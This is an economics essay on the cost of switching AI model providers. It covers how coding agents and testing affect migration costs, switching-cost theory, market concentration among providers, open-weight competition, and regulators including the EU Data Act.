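In the original example, two engineers took six weeks to change providers, or 12 weeks of work at $4,000 a week. The table below assumes a division of those weeks, since no one has published one. Suppose coding agents eliminated nearly all the work of changing the code, cut the work of refitting prompts by two thirds, and left the testing unchanged.

| Part of the move | By hand | With agents |
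|---|---|---|
| Finding and changing the calls | 4 weeks, $16,000 | A day of review and some computing, $1,000 |
| Refitting prompts and harness | 3 weeks, $12,000 | 1 week, $4,000 |
| Testing the new model | 5 weeks, $20,000 | 5 weeks, $20,000 |
| Total | $48,000 | $25,000 |

Coding agents cut the cost of switching by almost half, and testing's share of that cost rises from 42% to 80%. The firm that spends $5,000 a month and would save $1,500 a month by moving now recovers the cost in about 17 months instead of 32. If the price advantage lasts a year, a firm needs to spend about $6,900 a month to break even, down from $13,300. The testing that agents cannot speed up still costs too much for many small firms to profit from moving for price alone.

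The switching cost is much lower if the provider is about to retire the firm's model, because upgrading to the same provider's next model also requires new prompts and new tests, though not new calls. By hand, the upgrade costs $12,000 + $20,000 = $32,000, so leaving costs $16,000 more than staying. With agents, the upgrade costs $24,000 and leaving costs $25,000, so the switching cost falls to $1,000, which the small firm recovers in 20 days.

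So agents may not make it cheap to change models, but they can remove most of the extra work of changing provider. This assumes the rival's model needs no more testing and tuning than the current provider's successor model. If it needs one extra week, the switching cost is $5,000 and the payback takes a little over three months. Firetiger's 14-point gap before tuning suggests that a move to a cheaper model may need more than one extra week. A firm with a harness built for one provider would also pay more.

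Agents do less to shorten the time a switch takes. Lindy wanted several weeks of data on whether users stayed, and more computing power can't speed that up. A firm that loses its provider at short notice could have working code within a day, but would then have to either wait for such data or serve customers with a model it had barely tested.

### Whether checking now sets the cost

Checking a new model is expensive because detecting a small decline takes many answers. Suppose the shop's present model answers 95% of questions correctly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop by the usual statistical standard, the shop needs about 2,200 marked answers from each model. At a minute per answer, marking all 4,400 takes 73 hours, or about $7,300 of an engineer's time. Detecting a five-point drop takes only about 430 answers from each model and some 14 hours of marking.

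The machine time costs less. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the cost of running the full set of evaluations from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which is far broader than one firm needs. In mid-2026 that cost ranged from $640 for xAI's Grok 4.5 to $5,631 for Claude Fable 5.

A language model can mark the answers too, though people still have to mark a sample of a few hundred to correct for its mistakes. That takes hours, whereas marking the full set by hand takes weeks. If model graders become reliable enough, the five weeks of testing in the example could shrink to the length of the live trial.

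Companies disagree about how far to trust automatic checks. In VentureBeat's August survey on testing agents, 56% of companies that use autonomous agents said they already let some production changes through on automated test results alone, or were building systems to allow it within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the figure was 75% in July. The 19-point drop is probably due partly to a different set of respondents. The other 44% had no such plans in August, and at those companies human review will remain part of the work of changing models.

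VentureBeat's October figures are weak evidence that checking already makes up most of the work of a swap. Coding agents and gateways were in wide use during the 12 months the survey covers, and 70% of swaps still took weeks. But many of those swaps happened before the current generation of agents, and some of the companies may not have used agents at all. Marshall reports that even customers of Tetrate, which sells automatic routing among models, start with one team and extend the routing only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

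VentureBeat could easily collect better evidence by adding three questions to its survey: whether the new model came from a different provider, whether agents made the code changes, and how many of the weeks went into testing. If testing determines how long a swap takes, companies that already had a good evaluation set should report much shorter swaps than others, and using coding agents should make little further difference.

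An experiment could measure how much work a change of provider adds. A company with many similar programs, such as a software vendor with a separate assistant for each client, could move a random half of them to its current provider's newest model and the other half to a rival's model of similar ability. The same agents would do the patching and tuning for both halves, and engineers would log their hours until each program met the same quality standard. The difference in hours would be the extra work of changing provider, apart from the work that every customer has to do when a model retires.

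## What switching costs do to concentration among AI providers

Switching costs also affect prices. If leaving would cost a customer $48,000, its provider can charge somewhat more than a rival and still keep the customer, while a rival has to offer a discount to win it. Whether this concentrates the market among a few companies depends mostly on how fast the market grows and whether larger providers have lower costs.

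### A discount first, a higher price later

The simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer has two sellers, one buyer and two periods, and neither seller can promise a future price. Suppose two providers have equally good models, either would spend $500,000 a year to serve a certain firm, and switching providers would cost the firm $48,000. In the second year, the current provider can charge just under $548,000 and keep the firm's business, because the other provider cannot charge less than $500,000 without a loss.

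In the first year, both providers know that the winner will earn an extra $48,000 in the second. Each will accept a loss of up to $48,000 to win the firm, and competition pushes the first price down to $452,000:

first-year price = cost − switching cost = $452,000

second-year price = cost + switching cost = $548,000

The two prices add up to $1,000,000, the same total the firm would pay if moving were free, so the switching cost affects only the timing of the payments.

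This result does not hold under small changes to the economic model. A firm that can vary its use will run the language model too much while it is cheap and too little once it is expensive. Discounts can also attract customers who leave when the discount ends, so a seller may spend the money on marketing instead, and buyers then pay the high price later without having had the low one. Klemperer concludes that in most economic models switching costs raise sellers' profits.

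Some analysts think providers are still in the discount phase. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI use as partly subsidized and predicts that investors will force Anthropic to charge firmer prices. Higher prices have not appeared in the price lists, and Anthropic and OpenAI both cut their flagship prices by a fifth in 2026. Low prices can also have other causes, such as competition for new customers who are not yet tied to a provider.

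### How large the premium can be

A customer compares a one-time cost with a monthly saving, so the most an incumbent can charge above an equally good rival is

monthly premium = switching cost ÷ months in which the customer wants to recover it

If the customer wants to recover its $48,000 within 12 months, the premium is $4,000 a month. That is 8% of a $50,000 monthly bill and 80% of a $5,000 one. The table repeats the calculation for the lower costs that coding agents might bring.

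| Switching cost | Premium per month | Share of a $50,000 bill | Share of a $5,000 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000, by hand | $4,000 | 8% | 80% |
| $25,000, with coding agents | $2,083 | 4% | 42% |
| $1,000, with agents, when the present model is retiring anyway | $83 | 0.2% | 2% |

A provider that charged the full premium would therefore risk losing its customers each time it retired a model.

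The small firm has some protection, even though it looks the most exposed, because it pays the published price, which is the same for everyone. A provider that raised that price by 80% would drive away new customers, who have no switching costs. Large customers negotiate their own prices, so a provider could in principle raise each one's price by as much as its switching cost allows, but that is only a few percent.

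A rival can limit the premium further by paying for the firm's move. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) works this out for identical products and sellers that compete indefinitely. If a rival values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, an extra $4,800 a year for as long as the firm stays is worth $4,800 ÷ 0.10 = $48,000 to it. So if the incumbent's profit exceeds $4,800 a year, or $400 a month, the rival gains by paying the $48,000 to win the firm. A rival that expected to keep the firm for only two years would need about $2,100 a month. The $4,000 premium is therefore a ceiling, which applies when nobody offers to share the cost of the move.

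### Why moderate switching costs can lower prices

Dubé and colleagues then let products differ and buyers' tastes vary, so that buyers sometimes switch despite the cost. Each seller now has a reason to raise its price, because loyal buyers will accept the increase, and a reason to cut it, because every buyer it wins will probably buy from it again.

They could not solve this version algebraically, so they computed the prices numerically. As the switching cost rose from zero, the average price first fell and then rose. In their main example, a unit costs the seller 0.5 to make, and the average price stayed below its starting level until the switching cost passed 4, or eight times that. The price began to rise at a lower switching cost when products were more alike. When they assumed that sellers ignored the future, prices rose from the start.

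They also estimated switching costs from shoppers' purchases of orange juice and margarine, at 15% to 60% of the purchase price. At those levels, prices in the model were lower than with no switching cost, by as much as 18% in the version published in 2009. If a year of model use counts as one purchase, $48,000 is 8% of the larger firm's $600,000, which is below the grocery range, and 80% of the smaller firm's $60,000, which is above it. Groceries are a distant comparison, though, because changing brands doesn't require rewriting software.

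Cabral (2009), in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, explains that a small switching cost leads a buyer's current seller to raise its price and the challenger to cut its price by the same amount. If each is about equally likely to make the sale, the average price hardly changes. But the switching cost also makes every buyer more valuable in future, which gives both sellers a reason to cut prices.

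Cabral notes that this fails when the switching cost is large or one product is much better, because the current seller then makes most of the sales at its higher price. Coding may be such a case. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) observe in a Menlo Ventures report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, that coding users are quite insensitive to price and will pay more for performance.

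Rhodes (2013) finds that switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run than in the long run. Fabra and Garcia's *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* finds that higher switching costs raise current prices when one firm is much larger than the other, but make competition fiercer once the two are similar in size. They conclude that policymakers should worry about switching costs only in concentrated markets.

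### Why large shares can shrink

One might expect switching costs to help whichever provider is largest. Farrell and Klemperer explain why the opposite can happen when a seller has to charge old and new customers the same price. A seller with many loyal customers gives up a lot of money by cutting its price, while a small seller gives up little. The large one therefore charges more and wins fewer of the new customers. In a two-seller model by Beggs and Klemperer (1992), which they summarize, each seller's price is

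price = own cost + a + b × last period's share + d × (rival's cost − own cost)

where a, b and d are positive numbers. Because b is positive, a larger share means a higher price. The gap between a seller's share and its long-run share then shrinks by well over half in each period. If the long-run share is 50% and the gap shrinks by three quarters each time, a seller that starts with 70% has 55% after one period and 51% after two.

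The outcome reverses if larger sellers have much lower costs. A large seller can then charge less than its rivals, grow further and eventually take the whole market.

Market growth weakens the effect of switching costs because new customers have no provider to switch from. Suppose a provider has every customer in a market and never loses one. If the market doubles every year and every new customer chooses a competitor, the provider's share falls to 50% after one year and 25% after two.

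Something like this may have happened to OpenAI. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated in mid-2025 that business spending on model APIs had reached $8.4 billion, up from its November 2024 estimate of $3.5 billion, while OpenAI's share had fallen from 34% to 25%. If these are shares of spending, OpenAI's sales rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, so its share could have fallen without any customers leaving. OpenAI would have won about 19% of the added spending, and Anthropic, whose share rose from 24% to 32%, about 38%.

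Menlo's November 2024 report, as quoted by Willison (2024), attributes part of Anthropic's gain to companies that switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies most often named security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%) as their reasons for moving to a new model.

As growth slows, new customers account for a smaller share of each year's spending, and locked-in customers matter more. Farrell and Klemperer expect lower prices in fast-growing markets, where sellers invest in future customers. A seller short of cash has more reason to raise prices on existing customers. Farrell and Klemperer cite evidence that in recessions the supermarket chains with the tightest finances raised prices relative to other chains. Anthropic's large cloud commitments could also push it to raise prices in a slowdown.

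### Shares and concentration since 2023

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The table shows the index calculated from Menlo's estimates of the business market for model APIs. Menlo does not name every company, so the lower figure is calculated as if the rest of the market were made up of tiny companies, and the higher one as if it were a single company.

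| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Others named | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | None | 2,693 to 3,654 |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | Meta 9%, DeepSeek 1% | 2,131 to 2,300 |
| End of 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | None | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| November 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | None | 4,067 to 4,092 |

Concentration fell while Anthropic and Google took share from OpenAI, then rose as Anthropic moved ahead. By the latest figure, the market is as concentrated as one with about 2.5 equal-sized companies, down from nearly five in mid-2025. OpenAI had half the market in 2023 but lost the lead within two years, so any switching costs its customers faced did not protect its position.

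Part of the rise in Anthropic's share in late 2025 may come from a change in method. Menlo's mid-2025 shares measure how much companies used each model, while its year-end shares estimate how much they spent. Claude costs more than most models, so Anthropic's share would be larger when measured by spending even if no customer had changed anything.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its estimates put Anthropic ahead. Wang, Kahl and Xu, whose firm owns part of OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56% in January 2026, twice Menlo's figure from a month earlier. That share alone would add 3,136 to the index. The two investors disagree about who leads, but both describe a highly concentrated market.

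Other measures give other leaders:

- 方 (2026), in *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*, reports from Ramp's payment data that 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. But Claude Fable 5 had only 6% of the tokens and 11.4% of the spending, against 25% and 23% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
- TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in more than any competitor in July 2026, although its tokens cost more.
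- In the VentureBeat survey of August 2026, Marshall found that 33% of companies named OpenAI's as their main platform for running agents, 24% named Google's and 11% named Anthropic's. Those shares add up to an index of at least 1,770.
- In coding tools, a $34 billion market, two companies have 70% of the spending and one of them has more than half, according to Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. That gives an index of at least 2,900.

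Anthropic's growth does not match either version of the theory. In the Beggs and Klemperer model, a large seller charges more and loses market share. With strong economies of scale, it charges less and gains share. According to Menlo's figures, Anthropic charged more and its share still rose from 40% to 55%. Better or better-suited models would explain this more easily than switching costs, which can help a provider keep customers but give new customers no reason to choose it.

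### Training, computing power and distribution

The market for language models might have few large sellers even if switching were free, partly because of the fixed cost of training. Taboga cites estimates of the computing cost alone, from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A provider with $2 billion in sales could recover $192 million with about 10% of its revenue, while one with $200 million in sales would need nearly all of its revenue. Today's models probably cost far more to train. DeepSeek put the cost of the model underneath R1 at only $5.6 million, but that figure excludes earlier experiments, and some analysts have since doubted it.

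Serving customers also takes computing power. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded what it could serve, so new customers could not have moved there even with no switching costs. Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that computing power and energy were Anthropic's biggest hurdles.

Cloud companies strongly influence which model providers customers see. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through them. A bank that already buys from Amazon can add Claude to its existing contract, while a new provider would first have to pass the bank's supplier checks. Taboga adds that banks, hospitals and governments need a supplier they can hold to a contract, and downloading a model's parameters doesn't give them one.

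Investors seem to see cloud and consumer businesses as protection against competition from new models. Over the three trading days around Kimi K3's release, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, which mainly develop models, fell by 35% and 17%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also have cloud or consumer businesses, fell by about 1%. Taboga warns that other news moved prices on the same days, so the difference may not be due to Kimi alone.

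OpenRouter gives a rough idea of what happens when switching and supplier approval are both easy. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. Their volume nearly tripled in those six months, but others grew faster. Training and computing costs evidently did not keep newcomers out.

Token shares exaggerate the change, however. In 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.23. At those prices, a group of closed-model companies with 23% of the tokens would collect about 71% of the money if the other tokens went to open-weight models. By Menlo's figures, the top three providers have 95% of business spending. Switching costs are only one possible explanation for the difference.

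Some investors expect lock-in to outlast any technical lead. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months and that switching costs do not. Its example is Claude Code, which large companies have built into their systems for testing and releasing software. The claim is plausible for that kind of integration but weaker for prompts and tests, because upgrading to a newer model from the same provider disrupts those too.

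### Whether easy switching favors the leader

Low switching costs could make the market more concentrated. If customers can move in a day, the provider with the best model can take most of them at once. The effect is easy to calculate:

share next year = present share × portion who stay put + portion who choose again × share of those won

Suppose a provider has 30% of the market and the best model, and wins 60% of the customers who choose again. If 10% of customers choose again in a year, its share rises to 33%. If all of them do, it rises to 60%. The next year a rival has the best model, and the provider wins only 20% of those who choose again. Its share falls to 32% if 10% of customers choose again each year, and to 20% if all of them do.

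Easy switching makes the leader's share larger and less secure. Customers can move quickly between models from the same provider, where switching costs are low. Menlo found that within a month of Claude 4's release in 2025, 45% of Anthropic's customers were using Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. Far fewer customers in its survey changed provider.

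Even when customers can switch easily, a leading provider can keep its position if its current sales help it build the next leading model. More revenue buys more computing power, and more use yields more data about what customers want. Switching costs would then protect the second- and third-place providers, whose customers would otherwise leave whenever those providers fell behind. Differences in customers' preferences also protect them.

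A high Herfindahl index in a single year is poor evidence of lock-in. If customers were locked in, providers' market shares would change little from year to year, except for changes caused by new customers.

### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

Open-weight models restrain prices even for customers who never use one. Competition among hosts keeps the price of such a model near the cost of running it. A closed provider can then charge a customer at most

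highest price = price of the open-weight model + value of better quality + monthly switching premium

If hosts of an open-weight model charge $10,000 a month for the work, the closed model's better answers are worth $30,000 to the customer, and the switching premium is $4,000, the closed provider can charge at most $44,000 a month. If an improved open-weight model cuts the value of the quality gap to $5,000, the limit falls to $19,000. For large customers, the quality gap usually matters more than the switching cost.

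The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. Menlo put it at nine to 12 months in mid-2025. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

The best open-weight models are no longer very cheap. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at release, and it used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running the Artificial Analysis tests on it cost $2,437, 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than on Claude Fable 5, but it produced text at less than half their speed. GLM-5.2, a weaker open-weight model from Zhipu, completed the same tests for $712.

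The limit on what closed providers can charge also depends on whether customers would switch to open-weight models. Tully and colleagues found that open-weight models' share of large companies' use fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% at the end of 2025. Chinese models had only 1%. A company that refuses to use a Chinese model has to compare Claude's price with that of the best American open-weight model, which is further behind Claude than the best Chinese one. Rules against Chinese models, such as those the two House committee chairs proposed for federal contractors, would therefore raise the price that closed providers could charge.

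Developers may also stop publishing the weights of their strongest models. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but it will fall further behind newer ones. For now the trend is toward publishing, and OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA have all released open-weight models. Taboga compares this with the response to free software in the 1990s, when companies such as Microsoft and Oracle ended up selling services around programs that anyone could copy.

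### What competition authorities have said

Competition authorities have paid more attention to the ties between model developers and cloud companies than to customers' dependence on a model. But in September 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed principles for the market that included flexibility, meaning that customers should be able to switch between models or use several. In April 2024 the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia, and warned that these deals could let those companies shape the market in their own interest.

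The CMA decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic under its merger rules, and reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025.

In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the US Justice Department and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement that favored interoperability and choice among AI products. FTC staff warned in a January 2025 report that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic could raise the developers' own costs of switching cloud providers. France's competition authority raised a similar concern in June 2024 about the free credits that cloud companies give to AI startups.

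These warnings are about the cost to AI developers of switching cloud providers. Even if Anthropic found it hard to leave Amazon, the shop could still leave Anthropic. But a developer that can't choose among suppliers of computing power has higher costs to pass on to customers like the shop.

### Whether the EU Data Act reaches model APIs

One chapter of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, makes it easier to leave a "data processing service" and may cover model APIs. The Act defines such a service as one that gives customers on-demand access, over a network, to a shared pool of computing resources that they can scale up or down. The definition covers cloud storage and most software sold over the internet, but it doesn't mention language models.

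The Act seems to cover model APIs, because a customer gets immediate access to shared machines, pays for what it uses and can stop at any time. Claude sold through Amazon's cloud fits even more clearly. A provider could reply that it sells a model's answers and that the computing is incidental, but the same argument would exclude much ordinary online software that the Act was meant to cover. Until a regulator or court decides, coverage is likely but not certain.

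If the Act applies, a provider with European customers has several duties:

- The contract must let the customer leave with no more than two months' notice.
- The provider must normally complete the handover within 30 days.
- The customer can take its data, including what it put in and what the service produced.
- From January 12, 2027, the provider may not charge for the switch.

This would help a firm that stores conversations and files with its provider, because the firm could demand them in a usable format. It would do little to reduce the rest of the $48,000. The Act does not make a rival's model respond to old prompts the same way, and it lets providers withhold trade secrets. Because of the trade-secret exception, the firm probably could not take a fine-tuned model with it, although it could take its training examples.

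The Act also leaves room for long contracts, because its preamble allows fixed terms with a proportionate penalty for leaving early. A firm with a $30,000 monthly minimum could give two months' notice but might still owe part of the minimum payments for the rest of the term.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful comparison is between old and new customers with the same needs. Suppose OpenAI receives 45% of the API spending of firms that started buying in 2023, and 25% of the spending of similar firms that started in 2026. The 20-point gap would measure how much past choices still affect the market. Ramp could partly estimate this gap because it sees the same firms' payments over several years. Some of the gap would come from habit, so the full gap would be an upper limit on the effect of switching costs.

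Negotiated prices would be a more direct test of the theory. If providers discount first and charge more later, a renewing customer should pay more than a new one of the same size for the same model. The difference should be greatest just after a customer has finished building its software and should shrink as its model nears retirement. Providers hold the contracts that record these prices, and a competition authority could ask for them. It would also need the cost of serving each customer, because a provider's profit margin rises even when its prices fall if its costs fall faster.

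Europe's ban on switching charges could also help show what keeps customers from changing provider. If it leads more European customers than American ones to switch after January 2027, charges were part of the obstacle. If it makes no difference, the obstacle is probably engineering work, which the law does not cover. A slowdown in spending would be a harder test for providers, because they could no longer replace departing customers with new ones.
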